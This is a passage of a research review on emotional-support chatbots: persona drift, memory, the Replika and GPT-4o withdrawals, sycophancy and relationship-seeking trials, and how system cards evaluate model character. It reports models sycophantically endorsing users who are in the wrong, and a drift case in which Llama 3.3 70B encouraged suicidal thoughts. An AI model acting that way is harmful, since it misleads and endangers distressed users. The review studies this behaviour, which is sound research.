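Companies can make their chatbots respond calmly before that experiment is done. In simulations by Weilnhammer and colleagues, intervening when a conversation first began to escalate reduced the concerning behaviour. Acting early probably also makes the change less abrupt for the user, because a chatbot that had matched the sleepless man's excitement for fifty turns could calm him only by departing from everything it had written.

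## How consistent the chatbot is from one turn, session and version to the next

If a chatbot suddenly turned calm after fifty excited replies, the sleepless man might feel that someone else had joined the conversation. Such a change can happen halfway through a chat, when a user returns the next day, or after the company replaces the model. It may upset users because they expected the kind of reply that had helped before.

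### Drift within a conversation

Developers train a chatbot to behave as a helpful assistant, but its manner can shift during a long conversation, which researchers call persona drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. That model is now old, and there was no person in the conversation to bring it back to the subject.

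Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured drift inside three somewhat newer models. While a language model writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which partly reflect the character it is playing. The researchers told each model to play 275 characters, such as a consultant or a ghost, and recorded its average activations for each. They then subtracted the average across characters from the model's usual activations. The result is a direction they call the Assistant Axis, which gives every later reply a position:

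position = activations for the reply · Assistant Axis

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. A high position means the model is close to its usual manner, and drift appears as a fall in position over several turns.

Other language models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The three models stayed close to their usual manner when they helped with code or writing, but drifted much further in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

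The content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in a reply's position. Much of what looks like gradual drift may therefore be a response to increasingly emotional messages. Emotional disclosures tended to move these models away from the behaviour their developers had trained, though in one conversation, practical questions brought a model back to its usual manner.

Drift isn't always harmful. A model moved about equally far from its usual manner when playing an angel and when playing a demon, but it answered more harmful requests as the demon. Lu and colleagues also found that keeping the position from falling below a set level reduced harmful replies to manipulative prompts by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on tests of ability, including one of emotional intelligence. Tests with simulated users can't show whether real people would find the stabilised replies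 more calming.

Researchers who can't see a model's activations can score its replies turn by turn. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, sent the same scripted messages to three OpenAI models and had a language model rate each reply out of 10. In one script, a lonely retiree was becoming dependent on the chatbot. GPT-4o's score for recognising signs of crisis fell from 10 on the first turn to 4 on the eighth. The script began with no crisis to recognise and became harder as it went on, but GPT-5-mini still scored 9.87.

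Across all the scripts, the three models scored about 9.7 for keeping a stable persona. A chatbot can evidently keep the same persona while its judgement gets worse.

### Memory between sessions

If the service saved nothing, the woman with the biopsy has to explain everything again when she returns a week later, worried about a follow-up scan. There is only weak experimental evidence that users feel closer to a chatbot with a memory, though it seems obvious that they would.

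*Tailored to you* (2026) compared a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions with one that didn't. Users felt slightly closer to both with each session. Closeness averaged 4.18 with memory and 4.16 without it, a negligible difference (d = 0.03). Repeated use may create familiarity even when the chatbot remembers nothing. However, these ratings measure closeness rather than calm, and memory could matter more to someone who finds it painful to repeat her story.

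Expecting to be remembered may have an effect of its own. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) compared a chatbot presented as familiar with one presented as a stranger. Participants who shared facts in one session and feelings in the next were more willing to continue with the familiar chatbot. The difference appeared after the first session (5.48 against 4.43), before the chatbot had any earlier session to remember, and remained after the second (5.24 against 4.27).

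Some users want a chatbot to forget certain conversations. In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), six participants wanted to remove negative conversations so they wouldn't come up again, while another wanted to keep everything. One participant suggested blocking some memories temporarily and restoring them later. A reminder of last week's panic could help a user recall what calmed them, or it could start the panic again. A chatbot may also misremember, as the companion agent PAIR sometimes did.

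### Replika in 2023

In early February 2023, the maker of the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay from the app. Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) describes a man who had "married" his chatbot during a three-year relationship. One day it began rebuffing him. The company's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, said that Replika no longer allowed adult content. In late March, however, the company restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

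*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) compares Reddit posts from before and after this change with posts about OpenAI's later switch to GPT-5. Both changes provoked a backlash, but Replika users expressed more sadness and more often wrote that they had lost their companion's personality entirely. For both apps, signs of poor mental health were more common in posts by people who wrote about the chatbot as someone they were attached to.

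The same researchers asked Replika users how they would feel if they lost various things. Users expected to mourn their AI companion more than a favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant or car, but less than a pet. They didn't expect to be noticeably more disappointed, which suggests the feeling they anticipated was closer to grief. However, people often predict their own feelings badly.

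Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, read about 800 posts from five Reddit communities to see how people cope with such losses. Users who thought the change was permanent tended to look back on the relationship and move on. Those who thought they could reverse it often kept trying to restore the old companion, for example by feeding saved conversations into the app. One user described this as an addiction to a cycle of pain. Grief was more intense among users who called the chatbot by a personal name or referred to it as a partner, though the posts can't show whether speaking this way deepened the grief or only reflected it.

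### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the standard model in ChatGPT for 451 days. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) traces how OpenAI changed and eventually removed it.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Released GPT-4o |
| April 2025 | Reversed an update that had made it too flattering |
| August 2025 | Replaced it with GPT-5, then restored access after protests |
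| September 2025 | Confirmed that emotional conversations could switch to another model midway |
| 29 January 2026 | Announced its retirement |
| 13 February 2026 | Removed it from ChatGPT |

Users organised the protests under the hashtag #keep4o. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks.

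Some of the anger was about having no choice. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely to use the language of rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but not reliably more likely to express grief or betrayal. An update can therefore upset people by taking away control as well as a familiar partner. Letting people keep the old model for a while might help with both.

Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. About 40% gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of these, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, and 31% mentioned the model's style or the quality of its replies.

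These studies show what the protesters cared about, but not how the average user felt. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts. Wu's came from 6,270 accounts, which averaged almost ten posts each. OpenAI (2026) reported that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day when it announced the model's retirement. That figure understates demand because free users could no longer choose the model. It could also represent hundreds of thousands of people, given how many use ChatGPT.

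Measuring the average effect of the switch would require a random sample of users who rated their feelings before and after it. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports a randomised experiment on a related question, with 625 active ChatGPT users. Giving up AI for two weeks made people less lonely on average. But 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and all of them were willing to abstain for $40 a week. Someone grieving for GPT-4o would probably have refused. The average user may be better off without a chatbot while a small group suffers badly from losing one.

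Many protesters said the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. To test this, Keeman and Keeman ran 14 scripts about emotional problems five times on each model. GPT-4o scored 8.73 for empathy, o4-mini 8.80 and GPT-5-mini 8.83, and chance could explain the differences.

This doesn't prove that users imagined the change. The scores were all near the top of the scale, which leaves little room for differences, and the test used GPT-5-mini rather than the larger models that many ChatGPT users were given. The first author's company also makes the scoring tool, which researchers have yet to check against human experts. Most importantly, two replies can be equally empathetic but differ in humour, rhythm or word choice, and users may have missed the earlier style.

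Users may get used to a replacement chatbot. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 people who already used AI companions talked to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week. By the third week, they saw it more as they saw their own companions. But they still had those companions, so the study can't show how long someone takes to adjust after losing one.

OpenAI said that feedback about GPT-4o had shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it added settings for warmth and enthusiasm. These settings may help users keep some of the manner they are used to when the model changes. But users who moved to GPT-5.1 soon had to move again, because OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, according to the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

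### Unpredictable partners

Attachment researchers have long regarded inconsistent caregiving as a risk factor for resistant (or anxious) attachment. Keeman and Keeman cite this view when they argue that an unpredictable chatbot is risky for vulnerable people.

It would be more worrying for a caregiver to respond to the same cry with comfort one day and anger the next than to sometimes miss it, because the infant couldn't learn what to do when upset. Sometimes failing to respond isn't enough to make a caregiver inconsistent, because ordinary caregivers often miss a cry and then make up for it.

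The infant studies provide only indirect evidence for this. Jaffe and colleagues interpreted very tight vocal coordination as vigilance towards a partner who is hard to predict, but they did not measure unpredictability separately. Beebe and colleagues came closer by measuring how steady each partner's own behaviour was, though only from second to second. Neither study shows what happens when a caregiver is warm one day and cold the next, let alone when an adult's chatbot changes after months.

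Unpredictability could also keep people seeking comfort. In learning experiments, animals and people rewarded only some of the time often keep trying for longer after the rewards stop than those always rewarded. One reason may be that they take longer to detect the change. If a chatbot gives comforting replies 95% of the time, two cold replies in a row would happen by chance only once in 400 tries, so the user soon realises that something has changed. If it gives them half the time, the user would need eight or nine cold replies in a row to be equally sure, and until then it makes sense to send another message.

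GPT-4o may have become this kind of partner in its last months. Users could select it and still get a different model when the conversation turned emotional, which is when they were most likely to want the familiar one. OpenAI had also restored GPT-4o once, so users had reason to hope it would do so again. The users who kept trying to recover their old companions fit this explanation, but they may just have been the most attached. To test this, an experiment would have to vary how predictable the comfort is while keeping the total amount the same.

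### Steady values and a changing tone

Perfect consistency wouldn't be ideal either. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *She's Like a Person but Better*, surveyed 204 heavy users of Replika and ChatGPT and interviewed 30. Users liked that the chatbots were always available and tolerant, which can be a relief to someone who fears being a burden. But a chatbot that reacts the same way whatever users do isn't responding to them, and its approval doesn't help them judge whether they are making a mistake.

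Keeman and Keeman suggest that people loved GPT-4o partly because its replies were uneven. Users may remember an occasional brilliant reply and forget several ordinary ones. Their data offer limited support for this. The empathy scores of o4-mini varied even more and it never became a favourite, though few people used it for everyday conversation.

A good friend changes her tone to suit the situation but keeps the same values. She might joke with someone at a party and speak softly to him at a funeral, but on both occasions she would stop him from driving home drunk. A chatbot that never changed its tone would be less able to comfort people, but if its advice changed with the user's mood, it would be unreliable when the user most needed good judgement.

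Researchers could measure the two separately by sending the same distressing message in several contexts. The message might be, "I can't stop shaking. Should I take one of my mother's sleeping pills?" One rater would score the reply's stance, here meaning how clearly it advises against taking someone else's medicine. Another would score its tone, such as how warm it sounds. For each set of scores,

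variance = average of (score − mean score)²

The table shows invented scores out of 10 for two chatbots.

| Context | Chatbot A: stance | Chatbot A: tone | Chatbot B: stance | Chatbot B: tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New conversation | 8 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| After twenty joking messages | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| After twenty panicked messages | 7 | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| After a model update | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Variance | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

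Chatbot A becomes warmer when the user panics but gives nearly the same advice. A user might trust Chatbot B more because it always sounds much the same, but its advice gets much worse after a panicked conversation.

A researcher would need to repeat each context many times, because a chatbot can give different replies to identical messages. In one of Keeman and Keeman's scripts, a 17-year-old disclosed self-harm, and GPT-4o failed to recognise the crisis early on in two of five runs. The spread they report across all conversations doesn't isolate variation between runs of the same script, because it also includes differences between the 14 scripts.

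The earlier messages must not change what the right advice is. If the user had already mentioned taking another sedative, for example, the chatbot should object more strongly. Tone can also bias the stance scores. Keeman and Keeman cite research in which apologetic wording shifted language-model judges' safety preferences by up to 98%. To reduce this bias, another program could rewrite every reply in the same plain tone before scoring, and people could check that the rewriting didn't change the advice. The average score matters as well as the variance, since a chatbot that recommended the pill every time would show no variance in stance.

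## Warmth and agreement: mood in the moment and effects over weeks

A chatbot can be kind to a user while telling her that she is wrong, because its tone, its acceptance of her feelings and its judgement of her actions can vary separately. But chatbots often combine a warm tone with acceptance and praise, so researchers who compare a supportive chatbot with a neutral one may change all three at once.

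### Warmth, validation and sycophancy

Suppose the woman waiting for her biopsy result writes, "My sister forgot to call after my appointment, so I told our parents not to invite her for Christmas." The chatbot could give any of these replies.

| Reply | Warm tone | Accepts the feeling | Endorses the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm really glad you told me! What happened next?" | Yes | No | No |
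| "Hurt is an understandable reaction." | No | Yes | No |
| "Excluding her was the correct decision." | No | No | Yes |
| "Oh, that must have hurt so much! You were right to keep her away." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Oh, that must have hurt so much. Could she have mixed up the dates?" | Yes | Yes | No |

Warmth is a friendly, caring tone. Validation means treating a user's feeling as understandable, without judging what the user did about it. Endorsing the user's view or action is sycophancy if the chatbot would do so whether or not the view or action was justified.

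If a chatbot sides with a user in a quarrel with their sister, that single reply can't prove sycophancy, because the user may be right. A researcher could have the sister describe the same quarrel from her side and see whether the chatbot agrees with her too.

A sycophantic chatbot can contradict what a user says while still approving of what they did. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who thinks they did something wrong and hears, "You did what's right for you".

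### Agreement after a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues found that 11 language models, including GPT-4o, affirmed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did, on average. When given 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. Newer models may behave differently.

In the most realistic of the paper's three experiments, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot either affirmed their actions or disapproved of them. On a seven-point scale, people who had talked to the affirming chatbot felt about one point more in the right than those who had talked to the disapproving one. They were also half a point less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour.

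The other two experiments, with 1,605 people, used imagined conflicts and had larger effects. Participants read a reply and then wrote to the other person in the conflict. After a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after an affirming one.

For 804 of these people, Cheng and colleagues also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. The tone made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to reconcile. Endorsement changed their judgement with or without warmth, so making a sycophantic chatbot sound more formal probably wouldn't solve the problem.

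People rated the affirming replies 9 to 15% higher for quality, and rated their own likelihood of coming back about 13% higher. Many called the affirming chatbot objective or fair, which suggests they didn't notice how one-sided it was.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as approval, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from affirmation and how much from disapproval, which may have persuaded some people that they had behaved badly. The researchers also measured judgements and intentions, not distress. Someone who feels justified may calm down sooner that evening but then spend weeks upset about a quarrel that an apology would have ended. The researchers did not follow participants over time to test this.

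### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, included a neutral chatbot. Their five studies involved 3,075 people and 12,766 conversations with versions of GPT-4o. The sycophantic version supported users' views, the neutral version offered several perspectives without taking a side, and the challenging version questioned users' views. All three had the same instructions about tone and style.

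This design separates endorsement from warmth, but not fully from validation. To create the neutral version, the researchers had the model write a reply and then remove any validating or affirming language. This might have removed sentences such as "Hurt is an understandable reaction" along with the praise.

In the first study, 228 people each described a personal situation and rated the importance of different kinds of support, either from someone close to them or from an AI. They wanted more understanding and care (d = 0.77) and more recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64) from someone close to them than from an AI. They wanted practical advice about equally from both.

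In the second study, 391 people discussed their situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral version. The sycophantic version got higher ratings for care (d = 0.54) and recognition (d = 0.73), but not for practical advice. It therefore offered the support that people mainly wanted from friends and family.

The third study tested whether such a conversation changes what people expect from a friend, partner or relative. Among 592 people, those who had talked to the sycophantic version expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand them (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough (d = 0.26). That feeling could mean they were calmer, but it could also keep them from hearing another point of view.

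The longest study lasted three weeks and included 1,364 people. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of the three chatbot versions or to a group without a chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal topics. The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral group.

| Outcome | Difference in the sycophantic group | Effect size d |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for close people over the AI as a source of advice | Smaller | 0.19 |
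| Satisfaction with real social contact | Lower (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7) | 0.20 |
| Time spent with other people | None detected | −0.03 |
| Feeling understood by other people | None detected | −0.08 |
| Willingness to accept that one might be wrong | None detected | 0.01 |

People in the sycophantic group saw others as much as before but enjoyed it slightly less than the neutral group did. This may be because they compared the people they knew with the chatbot. The neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by people than by the chatbot, while the gap in the sycophantic group was only 0.13 points. People with smaller gaps tended to be less satisfied with their social contact. The researchers didn't assign the size of the gap, though, so this explanation is less certain than the drop in satisfaction.

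A drop of 0.19 points on a seven-point scale is small, and social satisfaction was an exploratory measure. The study compared the sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, so it can't show whether people would have been more satisfied with no chatbot at all. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Agreement matters most in such cases, so sycophancy might have had less effect in ordinary conversations.

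People felt better after talking to the sycophantic version than after either of the others. This advantage didn't grow over the three weeks, and the versions didn't differ in their effect on emotional well-being. But people felt increasingly understood by the chatbot, even though it had no memory of earlier sessions. A sycophantic chatbot may therefore become more attractive without making its users feel better in general.

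In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, those who discussed a conflict once with a sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who used a neutral version. Some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from the disapproving chatbot, although blaming someone is different from refusing to apologise.

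In the last study, 500 people had a short conversation with each version, without knowing which one they were using, and chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic version 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Each conversation lasted only three turns, so participants had time to notice praise but probably not to find out whether the advice worked.

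### Turning relationship-seeking up and down

Besides endorsement, a chatbot can appeal to users by joking, talking about its supposed feelings and experiences, and showing interest in being friends with the user. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, called this behavior relationship-seeking and varied how much of it people received.

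They did this by changing the activations of a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, while it wrote. First, they collected thousands of pairs of replies, in which one reply sought a relationship and the other kept its distance. They then searched for a list of numbers, called a steering vector, that made the first kind of reply more likely when added to the activations and less likely when subtracted. During a conversation, the software applied

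new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The trial used five values of λ, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (most relationship-seeking). At 0, the model behaved as usual.

A written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler than steering, but users can often persuade a chatbot to drop its instructions. In tests, requests such as "act more like a tool" changed the style of instructed models by about four points on a ten-point scale, but changed the steered model's style by less than a quarter of a point.

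For the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned the value of λ, whether people discussed emotional topics or British politics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

Relationship-seeking models improved people's momentary mood by 2.53 points more than relationship-avoiding ones did, on a 100-point scale. The improvement faded by about 0.12 points per session with relationship-seeking models and by 0.04 with relationship-avoiding ones, though the smaller decline could be due to chance. At those rates, the advantage would shrink by about 1.5 points over the month.

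After four weeks, relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on emotional health, a combined score for well-being, anxiety and depression. The estimate was zero, with a margin of 0.05 standard deviations either way, so the trial rules out all but a tiny average effect. Some people may still have benefited while others got worse.

Attachment did change. When the week's conversations ended, people who had talked to relationship-seeking models were 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale. They were also nearly 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in future and felt about 10 points better understood. Over the month, the sadness increased while the feeling of being understood declined. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting the chatbot more while getting less out of it.

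This pattern also appeared in individuals. About 23% of participants grew sadder about the endings while liking the chatbot less. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the pattern.

This is an early sign of dependence at most. The sadness rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, and people can be sad about losing a pleasant routine without depending on it. The researchers did not test whether participants had become worse at calming themselves without the chatbot.

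Liking and attachment both peaked when relationship-seeking was around λ = 0.5, and the strongest setting put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimated that the typical model released in 2025 behaved as if λ were 0.28, so making such a model slightly more relationship-seeking would have moved it closer to the peak.

Steering also made the model more sycophantic. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, a wider range than the trial used. Some of the effects on mood and attachment could therefore come from the model agreeing with users. A warm tone alone didn't affect people's judgement in the experiment on imagined conflicts, but developers who make a model warmer may unintentionally make it more sycophantic.

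After a month, people who had discussed emotional topics with the model had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who had discussed politics. Compared with people who had talked to the model only once, those who discussed politics had improved, while those who discussed emotional topics had stayed about the same. This suggests that daily emotional conversations did little good, rather than doing harm, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them.

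### Chatbots that help users reappraise

Neither trial tested a chatbot designed for reappraisal, which means changing how a person thinks about a problem. To do this, the chatbot has to question some of the user's beliefs. A man who thinks his partner left because he isn't good enough may feel better if the chatbot comforts him, but he will probably still believe it the next morning.

In *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress*, Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that asked 11 questions about a stressful situation. It first asked what had happened and what the person thought, felt and did. Then it asked whether the event justified such strong feelings, and how treating it as a challenge instead of a threat might help. People had to find new interpretations themselves because the chatbot did not suggest answers.

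Among 100 employees of an American technology company, stress about the situation fell by an average of 0.29 points on a five-point scale. The study had no control group, and people might also have felt less stressed after describing the situation in a diary or taking a break from work. Automated scoring of the conversations also showed less stress towards the end, but the questions had moved from what was wrong to what could improve, so the answers would probably have sounded more positive even if nobody felt calmer.

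Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe their work as a feasibility study, and it is mainly useful for showing what people thought of the method. Participants liked how the questions helped them organise their thoughts, but some found the conversation scripted. Participants also disagreed about how long the conversation should be and whether the chatbot should express empathy.

The breakup trial provides stronger evidence because it randomly assigned 254 adults to a chatbot or a survey. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* explains that a language model tends to validate users when it is told both to validate and to challenge them. The developers therefore divided the conversation into phases and gave the model instructions only for the current one. The phases were listening to the user's story, exploring a limiting belief, helping the user imagine other explanations and summing up what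 had changed. A second, background request to the model checked whether the user had really considered another interpretation.

Among people who answered the survey seven days later, distress had fallen by 9.23 points in the chatbot group and 3.68 in the control group (d = −0.70). At about one month, the decreases were 9.84 and 7.26 points (d = −0.26). The chatbot group kept its improvement, while the control group partly caught up. This suggests the conversation helped people recover faster but may not have changed how they felt in the end.

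The trial doesn't show that reappraisal caused the benefit, since listening and validation might have worked equally well. People in the chatbot group also saw a "breakup recovery score", which may have influenced their later answers. A third of participants didn't complete the seven-day survey. The average breakup was almost 18 months old, so the results may not apply to recent breakups.

The trials' effect sizes are not directly comparable. The breakup trial compared its chatbot with a survey, which is easy to outperform, while the trials of sycophantic and relationship-seeking chatbots compared them with other chatbots. The trials also measured different outcomes, and it is easier to reduce distress about one breakup than to improve someone's general well-being.

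A fairer experiment would compare three equally warm chatbots. One would only validate the user's feelings, one would also endorse the user's view, and one would validate the feelings and help the user reappraise the situation. If comfort brings brief relief and the benefits of reappraisal last longer, as research on human listeners suggests, the three groups of users might feel similar after half an hour and differ a week later. Ratings taken straight after the conversation would then miss the main advantage of reappraisal.

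### Heavy use and self-selection

These trials lasted a month at most, but many people use chatbots for much longer. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two large studies in 2025 that shaped the debate about long-term use. For the first, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automatic classifiers on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and collected 4,076 survey responses. Most people used ChatGPT for practical purposes or neutral conversation, and a small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content. An average across all users could therefore hide large effects on this group.

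In the second study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who spent the most time using it ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after accounting for differences at the start.

Participants chose how long to talk, so this doesn't show that longer use caused loneliness. If someone's closest friend moved away in the second week, she would probably become lonelier and use the chatbot more. Adjusting for her loneliness on the first day wouldn't correct for this, because her friend moved away later.

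Loneliness fell slightly across the whole group, but so did time with other people. The study had no chatbot-free control group, so holidays or the season could explain both changes.

Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, engaging voice. At equal amounts of use, people with the engaging voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, which seems to favour warmth. But the engaging voice also made people talk longer, for 6.16 minutes a day compared with 4.35 for text. People who typed for six minutes a day were unusually heavy users for their group, while people who talked that long were average, so comparing them undoes some of the benefit of random assignment.

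*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again after about 12 months. People who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

The researchers estimated the size of this path by multiplying its two steps. For how intensively people used chatbots, this gives

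−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

This means that someone whose use was one standard deviation more intense would have very slightly lower well-being, by about 0.02 standard deviations, through reduced contact with people.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that chatbots displace human contact, but they measured time with other people only at the second survey, so some participants may have had little company all along and used chatbots because of it. Depression could also lead someone to see friends less and talk to a chatbot more. 63% of participants did not return, and those who did had lower well-being at the start. The researchers corrected for this as far as their data allowed.

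### When chatbots relieve loneliness

Experiments that assign people to use a chatbot avoid much of the self-selection problem, and some have found benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger, and more than watching YouTube or writing a journal. This seemed to be mainly because people felt heard. Over a week of daily use, each conversation reduced loneliness, but the effect did not accumulate.

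The review also describes a six-week study in which students used a companion designed to support well-being. Their well-being improved compared with that of students who did not get the app, and they felt more connected to their university. This is evidence that a chatbot can help people over several weeks without drawing them away from others. But because the comparison group had no app, the study can't show which of the companion's features helped.

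Some benefits may be too rare to show up in averages. In one survey, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped keep them from attempting suicide. They could be wrong about what kept them safe, but if the app prevented even a few attempts, that would matter more than a slight change in average mood.

Other experiments found benefits from less AI use or more human contact. In one, people who mostly used ChatGPT for productivity became less lonely after two weeks without AI. In another, texting a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot. The human partners had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage, and they could also become friends or introduce each other to new people.

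## How evaluations of model character could use these methods

Trials that follow people for weeks can show how a chatbot affects them, but a company usually has to evaluate a new model before releasing it. This evaluation includes the model's character, meaning the manner and values it shows across conversations, such as how it treats someone who is upset. Most character tests score what the model writes, and few measure how a person feels after reading it.

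### What present tests score

*HEART* (2026) is a benchmark of emotional support built on 300 unfinished conversations between a person seeking help and a supporter. Language models and people each wrote the supporter's next message. Judges compared the messages in pairs without knowing who wrote them. When a pair included one message from a model and one from a person, human judges preferred the model's in 46.8% of cases and the person's in 35.8%, and called the rest a tie.

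Language models also scored five qualities. Attunement, the closest of these to contingency, covers how well a reply tracks the details and emotional signals in the conversation. Overall, the model judges agreed with human judges in 78.7% of comparisons, about as often as the human judges agreed with each other. Agreement fell to 61.3% in ambiguous cases, where people were also divided. When the models disagreed with people, they tended to favour warm messages that would have suited almost any conversation. An automated judge may therefore give too much credit to a kind reply that ignores what the user said.

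Every conversation in the benchmark ends with the reply being tested, so the person seeking help never answers it. The developers acknowledge that they measured how empathic a reply sounds to a judge, and that someone still has to measure how supported users feel. Some of them work at Hippocratic AI, whose model ranked second, behind GPT-5.

The classifiers that Phang and colleagues ran on ChatGPT logs cover both sides of a conversation. Each is a question that a language model answers with yes, no or unsure. Five apply to a whole conversation and detect themes such as loneliness or dependence. Another 12 apply to the user's messages, six to the chatbot's and two to a message together with its reply. One detects whether the chatbot calls the user by a pet name such as "honey".

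These classifiers lose most information about timing. The researchers marked a whole conversation if a single message triggered a classifier, so long conversations had more chances to be marked. A "yes" for seeking support doesn't distinguish a user who needed help at first and then settled from one who became more desperate with each reply. The classifier questions are public, so other researchers could apply them to each message and keep the answers in order.

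### What the laboratories report

When companies release a major new model, they usually publish a system card, a document that describes the model's tests and known weaknesses. In 2025, OpenAI added a test of emotional reliance. According to the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, a language model checks whether a reply breaks the company's rules on unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the new model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on a version of this test for users under 18.

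OpenAI built the newer test from difficult examples and warns that its scores don't show how often bad replies occur in ordinary use. A good score means the replies mostly followed the rules. Users could still come to depend on a chatbot that never broke the rules, simply because it is pleasant and answers at any hour.

Other tests cover whole conversations. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1, experts wrote descriptions of users, including their aims and tactics, and an older Claude model played those users. In the conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout in 60% of cases (±14 percentage points). In single-message tests on the same subject, 99.3% of replies to risky messages were harmless.

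The gap is smaller than it looks, because one bad reply fails a whole conversation. If its mistakes were independent, a model that got each reply right 95% of the time would pass only about 60% of ten-reply conversations (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6). But users have whole conversations, so the lower figure is closer to what they would experience with a similar model.

The 60% applies to the model without the instructions Anthropic adds in its chat app. With them, the figure was 94%. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* also found differences between chatbots' ordinary interfaces and the direct access programmers use. Researchers should therefore test the version people talk to. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 5.5 reported mental health results comparable to Claude Opus 5's, which were 69% without the app's instructions and 90% with them.

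System cards also report on sycophancy. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Tracking both makes sense because a developer could reduce flattery by making a model scold people. But these measures describe the model's replies, so they can't show whether an honest answer left a user calmer the next day than a flattering one.

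### Five borrowed designs

Researchers who study infants, couples and chatbot users have developed methods that would add the missing half. The table shows how five of these methods could be used to test a chatbot.

| Design | What the researcher varies | What the researcher scores | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption and return | Three flat replies in the middle of a normal chat | Distress before, during and after them | Distress stays higher than in an uninterrupted chat |
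| Replay | Whether some replies come from another user's chat | Change in distress, and whether users notice | The borrowed replies calm people just as well |
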